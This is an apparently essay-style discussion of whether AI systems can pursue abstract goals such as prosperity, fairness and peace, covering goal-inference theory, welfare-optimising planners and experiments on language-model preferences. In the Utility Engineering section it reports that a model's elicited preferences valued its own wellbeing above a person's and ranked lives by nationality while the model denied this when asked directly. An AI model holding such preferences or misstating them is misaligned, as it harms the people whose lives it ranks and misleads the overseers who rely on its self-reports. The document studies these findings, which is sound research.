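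McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They pair a system with an imaginary environment that reacts to the system's actions and signals at each step whether the system has succeeded, though the system may be unable to see that signal. The environment represents the system's beliefs about its surroundings, and the signal represents its goal. An observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if its behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The paper shows that every system has some pair of beliefs and goal that fits, though the pair may be trivial. For instance, if success never comes whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good, so the pair fits every system.

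They also ask when a package makes a system's behaviour the only best one. This is possible for all deterministic systems, which always do the same thing after the same history, and only for them. If tossing a coin between two actions were best, always taking the first would be just as good, so coin-tossing would not be the only best behaviour. (Limits on memory can create exceptions.) Even for a deterministic system, several packages usually fit. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength of their account, because they think observers can choose how to apply the stance as well as whether to apply it.

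Their framework also lets an observer update the beliefs attributed to a system after each step, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. But the observer must also assume that the system has not yet succeeded, even though it may have. If one success is all that counts, nothing the system does afterwards matters, so its behaviour only has to make sense for the case where it is still trying.

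Dennett's criterion deals with trivial attributions quite well. In a footnote, Dennett considers a cheat for the dotted pictures, which is to name one of them "F" and send that letter instead of 900 bits. This saves nothing in general, because a system that could name every possible picture of 900 dots would need names that take 900 bits. The goal of "doing whatever this system does" is a name of the same kind, because spelling it out means listing everything the system does. It also predicts nothing, since we have to watch the system before we know what its supposed goal is. But the councillor can say "It aims at prosperity" before the council bans business grants, and this implies that the next draft will raise incomes in some other way. So the objection is a good reason to reject "maximises some utility" as a definition of having a goal, but it doesn't show that the councillor's claim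 is trivial.

### Opposite goals that fit the same behaviour

A harder problem remains once the trivial goals are gone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows exactly how a person would behave in every situation and wants to work out what the person is after. They divide the person into two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, with whatever cleverness, bias and forgetfulness the person has. The observer knows only the resulting behaviour, or policy, π, where

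p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. So without an assumption about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any goal.

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation, and they find three absurd kinds of explanation among the simplest. Applied to the budget adviser, these are:

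- The adviser wants nothing, and its planner would have produced the same drafts for any goal.
- The adviser is perfectly rational, and what it wants is to write exactly the drafts that it writes.
- The adviser is perfectly irrational, and it wants to write anything except the drafts that it writes.

Each of these explanations is only slightly longer than a description of the drafts themselves. A sensible explanation, which separates what the adviser wants from the mistakes it makes, is longer. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the adviser wants the opposite and its planner reverses every preference. These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what that means, but only a very contrived language would avoid them.

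The council needn't worry much about the mirror-image reading, in which the adviser has poverty as its goal but consistently acts against it. An adviser that makes the town richer every year isn't pursuing poverty in any useful sense. Dennett also starts by assuming that a system is rational, and lowers that estimate only when its performance reveals flaws. Both arguments rely on an assumption about the planner, the part of the system that turns goals into actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer has to make such an assumption.

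The assumption helps less when a system is only partly competent. Suppose the adviser always recommends the best project for household income unless that project is in the harbour district, and no new data about the harbour ever changes this. It may want prosperity for the whole town but be unable to judge harbour projects correctly, or it may want prosperity for everyone except the people who live there. Both explanations predict the same drafts, so reading more drafts won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about which of one another's actions are irrational, so they must share assumptions about how human planning goes wrong. Nobody has similar assumptions about budget software. Knowing how the engineers trained the adviser helps, but somebody still has to decide which parts of its workings count as its goal and which count as errors.

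### Agent or device?

Despite these problems, several researchers have turned the intentional stance into a calculation. Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that takes a system from what it senses to what it does. An agent description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly takes the best available steps towards it. The observer starts by giving each kind a probability of one half, and then applies Bayes' rule:

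P(agent | behaviour) = G / (D + G)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is its probability averaged over all the device descriptions. The averaging matters because a large collection of rules can fit almost anything after the event, but its predictions beforehand are divided among many possible behaviours, so each one gets only a small probability.

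They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could depend only on what was directly in front of the triangle and on its last move, which still allowed more than a hundred trillion rules. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and could make mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 900 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, the odds still favoured the agent description, by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was so hard to reach by accident. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to 1. They also favoured the device description when the triangle followed the walls, although an onlooker might say that it "wants to avoid walls".

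In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It looked like a device if the observer assumed that agents never change their minds, and like an agent if the observer allowed an occasional change of goal. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. That figure is a little misleading, because giving each of the four directions an equal chance at every step would have predicted the moves better than either kind of description. In Dennett's terms, there was no pattern of either kind.

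These results depend on which descriptions the observer allows. "Running in circles" was not among the four goals, and if it had been, the first device might have looked like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. They also say the triviality problem can return in a more general version of their method. If an observer penalises device rules for the computing time they need but does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

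A fair comparison for the budget adviser would have to include good device rules, such as "copy last year's budget and add two percent". If a rule like that predicts the drafts as well as the goal of prosperity does, we don't need the goal to predict them.

### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott and colleagues measure how far a system is directed at a particular goal, instead of giving the probability that it is an agent. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy is a measure of randomness. The idea is to predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal with some degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible, and then to see how much better this predicts the choices than blind guessing. The definition is

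MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the system's policy, meaning how likely it is to choose each option in each situation.
- U is the utility function for the goal that we are testing.
- D is a decision, and the sum Σ runs over all the system's decisions.
- Pa_D, the "parents" of D, are the facts that directly influence the decision, such as the project descriptions that the adviser reads.
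- |dom(D)| is the number of options, so log (1/|dom(D)|) is what a blind guess scores.
- π_maxent is a model of something that pursues U. For every average utility that a policy could achieve, the candidates include the most random policy that achieves it, and "max" selects the candidate that best predicts the system.
- E_π is the average over the situations and choices that arise when the system follows π.

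Suppose the council gives the adviser two projects each year, in random order, and one is better for prosperity. Let the better project have utility 1 and the worse one utility 0. The candidate models are then policies that pick the better project with some probability q, regardless of the order. A blind guess between the two projects scores log₂ ½ = −1 bit.

If the adviser always picks the better project, the best model has q = 1 and scores log 1 = 0. Subtracting −1 gives a MEG of 1 bit. If the adviser picks the better project 75% of the time, the best model has q = 0.75. Its average score is 0.75 × log 0.75 + 0.25 × log 0.25, which is about −0.81, and subtracting −1 leaves about 0.19 bits. The full set of results is:

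| How often the adviser picks the better project | Best q | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 bit |
| 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.19 bits |
| Half the time, at random | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Never | 0 | 1 bit, or −1 with a sign added |

In a single decision like this, each candidate model gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. It is 0 for a coin-tosser, about 1.1 for the 75% adviser, infinite for the perfect one, and negative for one that prefers the worse project. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so one bit is about 0.69 on their scale. In their example, a mouse that goes towards some cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, or 0.28 bits.

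The last row of the table follows from the definition, though it looks like a mistake. An adviser that always picks the worse project is as predictable as one that always picks the better, and neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can multiply the score by the sign of the difference between the system's average utility and a random policy's, which turns the 1 into −1. They leave the sign out for simplicity. Without it, an adviser that always helps the town scores as highly for the goal of poverty as for prosperity. This is the same mirror image that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

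The formula can't make up for a badly designed test. An adviser that always picks the first project on the list scores 0 for prosperity if the council shuffles the list, but the full 1 bit if the better project always comes first. The formula also compares the goal only with guessing, so even a thermostat gets the maximum score for keeping a room warm. Orseau and colleagues set a harder test by comparing the goal with device rules.

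The measure's maximum score grows with the number of decisions, because each decision gives another chance to see evidence of the goal. Ten correct yearly choices between two projects would score 10 bits. A system also scores 0 for any outcome that its decisions can't affect. If the council throws every draft away, the adviser's MEG for prosperity is 0, even if its drafts respond to circumstances in all the right ways. To credit the adviser with the goal, we would need a model of what would happen if the council adopted the drafts, and the observer would have to choose that model.

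MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to cases where nobody knows the goal by testing a family of utility functions. The score then depends heavily on which family is chosen. If the family includes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does, every deterministic system gets the highest possible score. So the score is informative only if someone has already narrowed the family to sensible goals.

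Xu and Rivera try to avoid relying on one particular goal. They count a policy as goal-directed if it looks near-optimal for some sparse reward, meaning one available in so few situations that getting it requires looking ahead. In small artificial worlds with ten states, the most informative feature was whether a policy tended to stay in the same state. They also fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B, using training signals on either a few pieces of each text or all of them. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of model by their internal activity, and it still worked on models fine-tuned on other maths problems. This falls well short of finding a goal, because the classifier detects traces of a training method, and a model that learned from sparse signals need not be pursuing anything.

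### Why language models are harder to read than animals

Orseau's and MacDermott's calculations both need a list of goals the system might have, and for animals biology provides one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about an animal's goal in most situations. They also say that knowing any two of beliefs, desires and actions often lets us work out the third. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. With a language model, we see only the actions and are unsure about both the desires and the beliefs.

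Smith and colleagues doubt that it is much use to say a language model's goal is to do well on its training objective, though that is the obvious candidate. They think it is like saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. Natural selection favoured fitness, but a fox chasing a hen doesn't have fitness in mind.

A language model's beliefs are also less stable than an animal's. To find out what a dog believes, we can change its circumstances and see what it does. If we describe new circumstances to a language model, it may change its belief or it may just role-play, and it can be hard to tell which. When people say one thing and do another, we usually judge them by what they do, but we can't do this with a model that only chats. Smith and colleagues think that models which write software or use tools may be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict their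 words.

Their argument is about evidence, and it doesn't imply that language models have no goals. They themselves attribute mental states to models. A programmer who says that a model "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it uses another, and corrects the prompt accordingly, often gets the desired result.

Researchers can also look for beliefs and desires inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for representations. Some of it comes from a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal activity, classified each of the 64 squares as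 black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well in games that began with an opening move left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

Representing the board is not the same as wanting to win, though, and Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on dispositions. The best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of a goal. As evidence against, Goldstein and Levinstein mention that users set these agents' goals, that the agents start each session with no memory of the last, and that their behaviour comes from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order of priority.

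Some of these objections are stronger than others. The hospital cleaner who replaced the mops also got her purpose from someone else. Memory depends on how a developer sets up the agent, and many agents now have some. The patchwork objection is more serious because it could explain why a small change in wording sometimes completely changes a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

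Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals. In that case the councillor could say that this year's session aims at prosperity, but would have to check again next year. The other is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. Then the adviser would pursue prosperity only because that pleases the council, and would presumably help a council that preferred to make the town poorer. Testing language models in varied circumstances can help to decide between these possibilities, and Goldstein and Levinstein call for more such tests.

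### What looking inside can't replace

Goldstein and Levinstein expect progress to come more easily from studying language models' internals than their behavior, because researchers have limited evidence about the behavior but complete access to the internals. Friedman and Duede (2026) disagree in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that nobody can tell which mental state an internal pattern amounts to without seeing what the system does in many different settings.

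Suppose a probe finds a pattern inside a model that is active whenever the model processes a true sentence. The pattern might be a belief, but it might also be what philosophers call acceptance, which is treating something as true for the purpose at hand. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. A belief should change with the evidence but not with the setting, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To find out which one a model has, researchers need to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the pattern responds. Some early truth probes failed even a simpler test because they stopped working on sentences with a negation, though later methods have overcome much of this problem.

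In another case, researchers found that while a model was preparing to end a line of a rhyming couplet on one word, a rival rhyme still influenced how it wrote the line. One philosopher took this as evidence that the model lacked the commitment that a real intention involves. Friedman and Duede reply that people also leave room for a plan B while they carry out plan A. The same finding can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the model had a real intention.

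Friedman and Duede borrow an analogy from neuroscience. Someone who studied a single ostrich feather would never discover that birds fly. We have to see birds flapping their wings before we can ask what feathers contribute. For a language model, they propose varying its training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the conversation it can see. They think researchers should keep looking inside models, but let behaviour guide the search.

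This seems right about goals. Suppose engineers find a pattern inside the budget adviser that becomes active whenever a draft would raise household income. The pattern could be part of a goal, a label for the topic, or a prediction of what the council wants to read. To find out, the engineers could suppress the pattern and see whether the adviser stops looking for ways to make the town richer. In the maze experiments, too, the parts of the network that tracked the cheese were good evidence of a goal largely because altering them changed where the mouse went.

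Looking inside the adviser can still save a lot of time. A council can't test every circumstance, and the adviser may behave perfectly in all the ones the council tries. If the engineers find that the adviser's choices depend heavily on one optimistic number in the forecasting software, they know to change that number first.

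## Can a system's goal be something as abstract as prosperity, fairness or peace?

The rules of chess define which positions are wins, so an observer who suspects a program of trying to win knows what to look for. But people don't agree on what prosperity, fairness and peace mean or how to measure them. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called such notions "essentially contested concepts", because using them involves arguing about their proper use. Engineers therefore train a system on a proxy, and their choice of proxy usually favors one disputed meaning over others.

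### Three households and four measures

Suppose the town has only three households. The budget adviser can recommend plan A, which leaves the households with incomes of 10, 20 and 90 (in thousands), or plan B, which leaves them with 30, 35 and 40. Plan A gives a higher total income, 120 against 105, but the poorest household gets 10 under plan A and 30 under plan B.

Two other measures take account of everyone's income but give more weight to the poor. One is the sum of the logarithms of the incomes, which makes a doubling count equally for a rich household and a poor one. The other is total income times one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all incomes are equal and close to 1 when one household out of many has everything. For n households with incomes x₁ to xₙ, the coefficient is

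G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

In plan A the gaps between households are 10, 70 and 80, which add up to 160. The formula counts each gap twice, so G = 320 / (2 × 3 × 120) = 0.44. Multiplying 120 by 0.56 gives about 67. In plan B the gaps are small, so G is 0.06 and the result is about 98.

So plan A wins on total income and plan B wins on the other three measures. But the council may never have seen the adviser face such a choice. Suppose that last year it recommended incomes of 25, 35 and 45 over incomes of 20, 30 and 40. Every household does better, and the recommended plan is ahead on all four measures. Ten years of similar recommendations would be good evidence that the adviser pursues higher incomes in some sense, but no evidence about which measure it pursues. This is a case of the general problem that several goals can fit the same behaviour, and here the council can do something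 about it by offering the adviser choices on which the measures disagree:

| Plan | Incomes | Total | Sum of logarithms | Total × (1 − Gini) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 90 | 120 | 9.8 | 67 | 10 |
| B | 30, 35, 40 | 105 | 10.6 | 98 | 30 |
| C | 20, 40, 60 | 120 | 10.8 | 93 | 20 |
| D | 25, 50, 60 | 135 | 11.2 | 112 | 25 |

The council can ask an adviser to choose between plan B and each of the other plans. An adviser whose goal is to maximize total income will never choose B. If the goal is to maximize the sum of logarithms, it will choose B only over A. If the goal is to maximize the Gini-adjusted total, it will choose B over every plan except D, and if the goal is to maximize the lowest income, it will always choose B.

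Three choices are therefore enough to tell these four goals apart, but other goals are possible. Maximizing the median income, here the middle household's income, leads to exactly the same choices as maximizing the sum of logarithms. To tell those two apart, the council could offer a choice between plan B and incomes of 10, 36 and 40, which have a slightly higher median but a much lower sum of logarithms. Nobody can list every possible measure in advance, so the council can only rule out the ones it thinks of.

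### Disputes that better data won't settle

All of these measures are about money. Total income goes up when a grandmother stops looking after her grandchildren for free and the parents pay a nursery instead, even if nobody is better off. Measuring happiness would avoid this problem but raise another. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that there is no single kind of welfare that everyone wants. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, an article about his book of that name, explains that ascetics value happiness less than hedonists do, so a council that maximises happiness favours the hedonists. The article also cites Amartya Sen's observation that people brought up to expect more from life, as men often are, need more resources to reach the same level of satisfaction.

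Fairness has precise definitions, but they conflict. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main ones for dividing up items that can't be split. A division is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total value, by their own valuation. It is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's share. A weaker definition, "envy-free up to one good", allows envy that would disappear if we removed one item from the envied share. Suppose the council has one vacant allotment and two residents who want it. An adviser told to be fair couldn't satisfy either of the first two definitions, but would satisfy the third by giving the allotment to either resident. None of the three definitions depends on who needs the allotment most or who has waited longest.

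People who use the same word may be asking for different things. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested eleven language models on medical dilemmas and found that all of them chose justice more often than any other ethical principle. But the models mostly took justice to mean equal shares, and much less often giving more to those who need more.

### The AI Economist

An early system trained on a formula for a good economy was the AI Economist, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built to design taxes. In their simulation, four workers moved around a grid, gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. The least skilled earned 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker learned by reinforcement learning to earn coins without too much effort. A separate program, the planner, set tax rates for seven income brackets ten times in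 each run, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the workers. The planner could see what workers earned but not how skilled they were. It also learned by reinforcement learning, and its objective was

social welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × n/(n − 1), a rescaled version of the Gini measure that is exactly 0 when one worker has everything. (With this rescaling, plans A and B would score 40 and 95 instead of 67 and 98.)

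The planner's taxes scored 16% higher than the next best system on the planner's own objective, equality times productivity. That system used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge doesn't explicitly aim at this objective. Compared with an economy without taxes, the planner's taxes increased equality by 47% and reduced productivity by 11%. Zheng and colleagues also tried a tax schedule from the simulation on people recruited online, who played a simplified game for real money. There it did about as well as the Saez taxes on equality times productivity, and better on a measure that gives extra weight to the poorest players.

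The planner pursued a goal, at least inside the simulation. It learned from the effects of its taxes, which is Butlin's condition for having a goal, and its taxes still worked well after workers learned to pay less by alternating between high and low incomes. Whether that goal was a good economy depends on whether we think the formula describes one.

The formula contains value judgments that are easy to miss. If we rank the workers from poorest to richest, equality times productivity is a weighted sum of their coins, in which the worker in position k has a weight of 2(n − k)/(n − 1). With four workers, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. An extra coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest worker and nothing if it stays with the richest. The richest worker's earnings raise the score only through the taxes that go to the others. The formula also leaves out effort, which the workers learned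 to avoid. If a new tax schedule made everyone work twice as hard for slightly more coins, the planner's score would go up.

Many people would reject one or both of these judgements. Zheng and colleagues made them by choosing the formula, but said that their method could use any other and did not endorse the resulting taxes for the real economy. In a follow-up paper, also called *The AI Economist* (2021), they trained separate planners on two objectives. In one four-worker setting, the planner trained on the sum of the workers' utilities beat the Saez taxes by over 8% on that sum, and the planner trained on equality times productivity beat them by over 12% on that product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which reviews this work, points out that the ranking of tax systems depends on which welfare function the researchers choose. *Online Social Welfare Function-based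 Resource Allocation* (2026) describes families of welfare functions whose weights researchers can adjust gradually, including one that ranges from counting everybody equally to counting only the worst-off person.

### Planners that can read the word "fair"

Newer versions use language models, which have at least been trained on a great deal of text about good economies. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays both the planner and up to a hundred workers, whose invented biographies draw on US census data. The welfare score is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax. One of the planner's prompts contains instructions to use past data "in order to maximize SWF" (social welfare function) and lists the best tax rates so far with their scores. A planner could follow those instructions without any idea of what a good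 economy is. It also needed some help to keep pursuing the score. When the researchers removed the prompt's guidance about settling on rates that had worked well, welfare fell from 84.9% to 63.0% of the best achievable.

In some runs, the simulated workers could vote to replace the planner, which set their taxes, with a challenger, but Karten and colleagues still chose the welfare score used to judge the results. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that another language-model planner improved equality without losing much productivity, and presents this as a path towards a more equitable and prosperous society. The results support the claim about equality and productivity, but calling the outcome prosperity is the researchers' interpretation.

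In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave their models the abstract goal in words. Each of twenty language models played the mayor of a small town and had to assign paid tasks "fairly and efficiently" to twelve members, played by smaller models. A mayor's score was the return on the work multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member received. The best model scored 30.1. A simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5, and a rule that picked only from the most cost-effective members scored 31.2, although its results were extremely unequal. Assigning tasks at random scored 27.6, better than fifteen of the twenty models.

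A random procedure doesn't pursue anything, so a decent score here is poor evidence that a mayor pursues fairness. A low score doesn't prove that a mayor isn't pursuing fairness either, since it might think it fair to give work to whoever does it best. But the mayors received the Gini coefficient after every task and were told in their instructions that higher values meant more inequality, so they had a strong hint about which kind of fairness the researchers meant.

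### Two kinds of peace

Peace seems easier to measure, because we can count the people who die in fighting. But Johan Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, argued that if peace is the absence of violence, and violence only means deliberate bodily harm, "highly unacceptable social orders would still be compatible with peace". He accepted that definition of peace, but defined violence as whatever causes the difference between how people's lives go and how they could have gone. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century may have been unavoidable, but Galtung counts one today as violence because medicine could have prevented it.

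On this definition, violence can occur without anyone committing it. Galtung calls violence personal when someone commits it and structural when it is built into how a society works, as when the upper classes live twice as long as the lower classes. GSDRC's *Violence, Peace and Peace Research*, a summary of the article, calls the absence of personal violence negative peace and the absence of structural violence positive peace. In *Positive Peace*, Kappler mentions a ceasefire after a war as a common form of negative peace and writes that positive peace also requires social justice.

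Suppose a government asks an AI system to plan for peace in a valley where two communities have been fighting over water. One plan puts soldiers at every well. Killings fall from forty a year to none, but the poorer community still gets too little clean water, and fifty of its children die of disease each year. The other plan shares the water equally. Angry landowners kill five people in the first year, but almost no children die of disease. A system that pursues negative peace should choose the soldiers, and one that pursues positive peace should share the water. An observer who meant the other kind of peace would conclude that the system had failed or had never been aiming at peace.

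Positive peace is also much harder to turn into a score. A count of killings can be wrong, for instance if reporters leave the valley, but killings can at least be counted. Structural violence depends on how people's lives could have gone, which changes with knowledge and resources. If scientists develop a cheap vaccine and nobody distributes it, there is more violence in Galtung's sense even though nobody's health has changed. A fixed target for life expectancy would miss this, so a system pursuing positive peace would have to keep revising its estimate of what was possible.

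Galtung admits that deciding which possibilities count is "highly problematic". He suggests relying on values that most people share, so that low literacy can count as violence but a low number of Christians can't. A system would therefore also have to know what people value. Galtung adds that because it's hard to be completely against peace, people say almost any policy serves it. Everyone can approve of an instruction to "promote peace" because it leaves the difficult choices open.

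### Pursuing prosperity as prosperity

A woman at a party is looking for her husband, who is the tallest man in the room. If a taller man walks in, she keeps looking for her husband, because she was never looking for him on account of his height. Similarly, total income and prosperity might always rise together in one town. An adviser that pursues total income would then in fact be pursuing prosperity, but not because it is prosperity. The difference would matter only if total income and prosperity stopped rising together.

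Someone whose goal is prosperity itself uses income figures as evidence of it, much as a doctor uses a thermometer to find out whether a child is ill. The doctor ignores the reading if the child has been holding the thermometer against a hot-water bottle. A system that pursued high readings for their own sake would have no reason to ignore it, and might even heat the thermometer to produce one.

A purely numerical optimiser that forecasts total income for each draft and picks the highest has no way to represent a difference between its forecast and prosperity. If the council points out that nursery fees are inflating the figures, an engineer can correct the formula, but then the engineer, not the optimiser, has used the concept of prosperity. The same was true of the AI Economist's planner. Such a system aims at prosperity only in the sense that its target currently correlates with prosperity.

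A language model can explain why the nursery fees are misleading, which suggests that it has the concept of prosperity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several arguments that a model could have such concepts. Piantadosi and Hill hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. People, too, learn what justice is without seeing it. Dworkin had a similar view of political values, writing in a passage Knight discusses that defending a particular conception of equality means drawing on other values. So a model that connects prosperity with health, debt, security and work in roughly the way people do has a good part of the concept.

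A copied word can also keep its reference, as with the photocopied page about Shakespeare, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words a model learned from people do so too. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. This objection won't persuade anyone who thinks that language models have intentions. But even if a model can borrow words, nobody has the authority to say what "fairness" refers to, as astronomers do for "Andromeda". A model that takes the word from its community also inherits the disagreement about what it means, as each of us does.

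A system can have the concept of prosperity without having prosperity as its goal. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) observes that theories of borrowed reference don't explain what inside a model would let a word's reference guide the model's behaviour. A model might discuss prosperity well and then, when asked for a budget, copy last year's. To test whether the concept guides the adviser's choices, the council could show it that one plan's extra income comes entirely from nursery fees, without telling it what to conclude. If the adviser pursues prosperity as such, it should value that plan less, and its judgement should not change merely because the council rewords the question.

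Some models seem to fail the second part of this test. Han and colleagues asked models whether their own share of some treasure was acceptable, and examined the reasoning of three of them. That reasoning was mostly about proportional shares or the absence of envy. When the question was instead whether to accept a swap, the reasoning shifted to what the model itself would gain. Envy-free divisions were an exception, because the models identified them as envy-free however the question was worded. An adviser like this would have several ideas of fairness, but the wording of the instruction would largely determine which one it acted on.

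### People's goals are vague too

A natural reply is that all this applies to people too. Most councillors who want the town to prosper have never chosen between total income and the sum of logarithms. They might disagree about plans A and B, or be unable to decide, and we would still say that they want prosperity. Han and colleagues also mention evidence that people's judgements of fairness depend on how researchers ask the question, so sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself show that a system lacks the goal.

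The reply shows that a goal doesn't need an exact measure. But it does little to support the case for the numerical optimiser, which has an exact goal, total income. The optimiser ranks plan A above plan B, and would still do so if plan A left the poorest household with nothing, as long as the total was higher. A councillor who was unsure how to rank the original plans would probably have no doubt in that case.

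The comparison is more favourable to language models. Anthropic deliberately leaves the content of Claude's values partly open. Askell and Carlsmith write that by "good values" they don't mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values", and they hope for practical wisdom in applying values to real situations. A model trained this way might hesitate between plans A and B for the same reasons as a thoughtful councillor. To count as pursuing prosperity, it would need to get the clear cases right, for example by rejecting a plan that makes every household poorer and sicker. It would also need to notice when a measure stops tracking how people are doing, and change its recommendations.

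Even then, we would learn very little about the disputed cases if we were told only that the adviser aims at prosperity. If it consistently chooses plan A, the councillor could tell the newspaper that the adviser aims at the highest total income. The household living on 10 thousand could then object to that goal without having to argue against prosperity.

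## Do today's language models act as if they had such goals?

The council could begin by asking the adviser what it cares about, but a language model's answer is only a professed value. Since 2025, researchers have tried to learn more by making models choose between outcomes, offering them prizes, having them play games and reading their internal activity. Few of these experiments are about prosperity or peace as such, but many are about things that social goals involve, such as lives saved, child poverty and fair shares.

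### From choices to a utility scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. For each pair they used, the researchers asked the question repeatedly, in both orders, to find the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

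They then looked for a utility scale that could explain the choices. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, as if the model's liking for it varied a little from one occasion to the next. The chance that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and bigger gaps give probabilities closer to 100%. Suppose "child poverty halves" has an average utility of 1.0, "the town gets a new stadium" has 0.4, and both have a spread of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.6 / 0.71), so the model should choose less child poverty about 80% of the time. Software adjusts all the utilities until the formula matches the observed choices as closely as possible. The formula can't match the choices well if the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

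Circular preferences were rare in the largest models, at under 1% of the triples tested, and the fitted utility scales predicted choices better in more capable models. Capable models also tended to value a gamble at roughly the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes, in line with decision theory. Mazeika and colleagues could partly predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

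The models had some preferences that no developer would have wanted. The researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives, so every doubling of N adds the same amount. They then compared the curves for two countries to calculate how many lives in one country a model valued as much as one life in the other. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

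They conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that larger models increasingly use them to guide decisions. The second claim is harder to accept than the first, because consistent preferences don't have to guide decisions. A film critic may rank 500 films with perfect consistency without trying to get any of them made. The question about the painting comes closer to a decision, but the model only has to name a painting, and nothing happens to the others.

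Another problem is that models' choices can depend on how they are asked. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites studies in which choices changed with the order of the options, the way the task was presented or the method of asking. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the order bias but can also hide it, because a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent between the two. Still, this problem casts more doubt on exact exchange rates than on broad rankings. Later experiments found almost perfect agreement that saving more people from one country is better than saving fewer.

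### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model had the goal of reducing child poverty, it might write a better essay when a good essay would achieve that. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this idea on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

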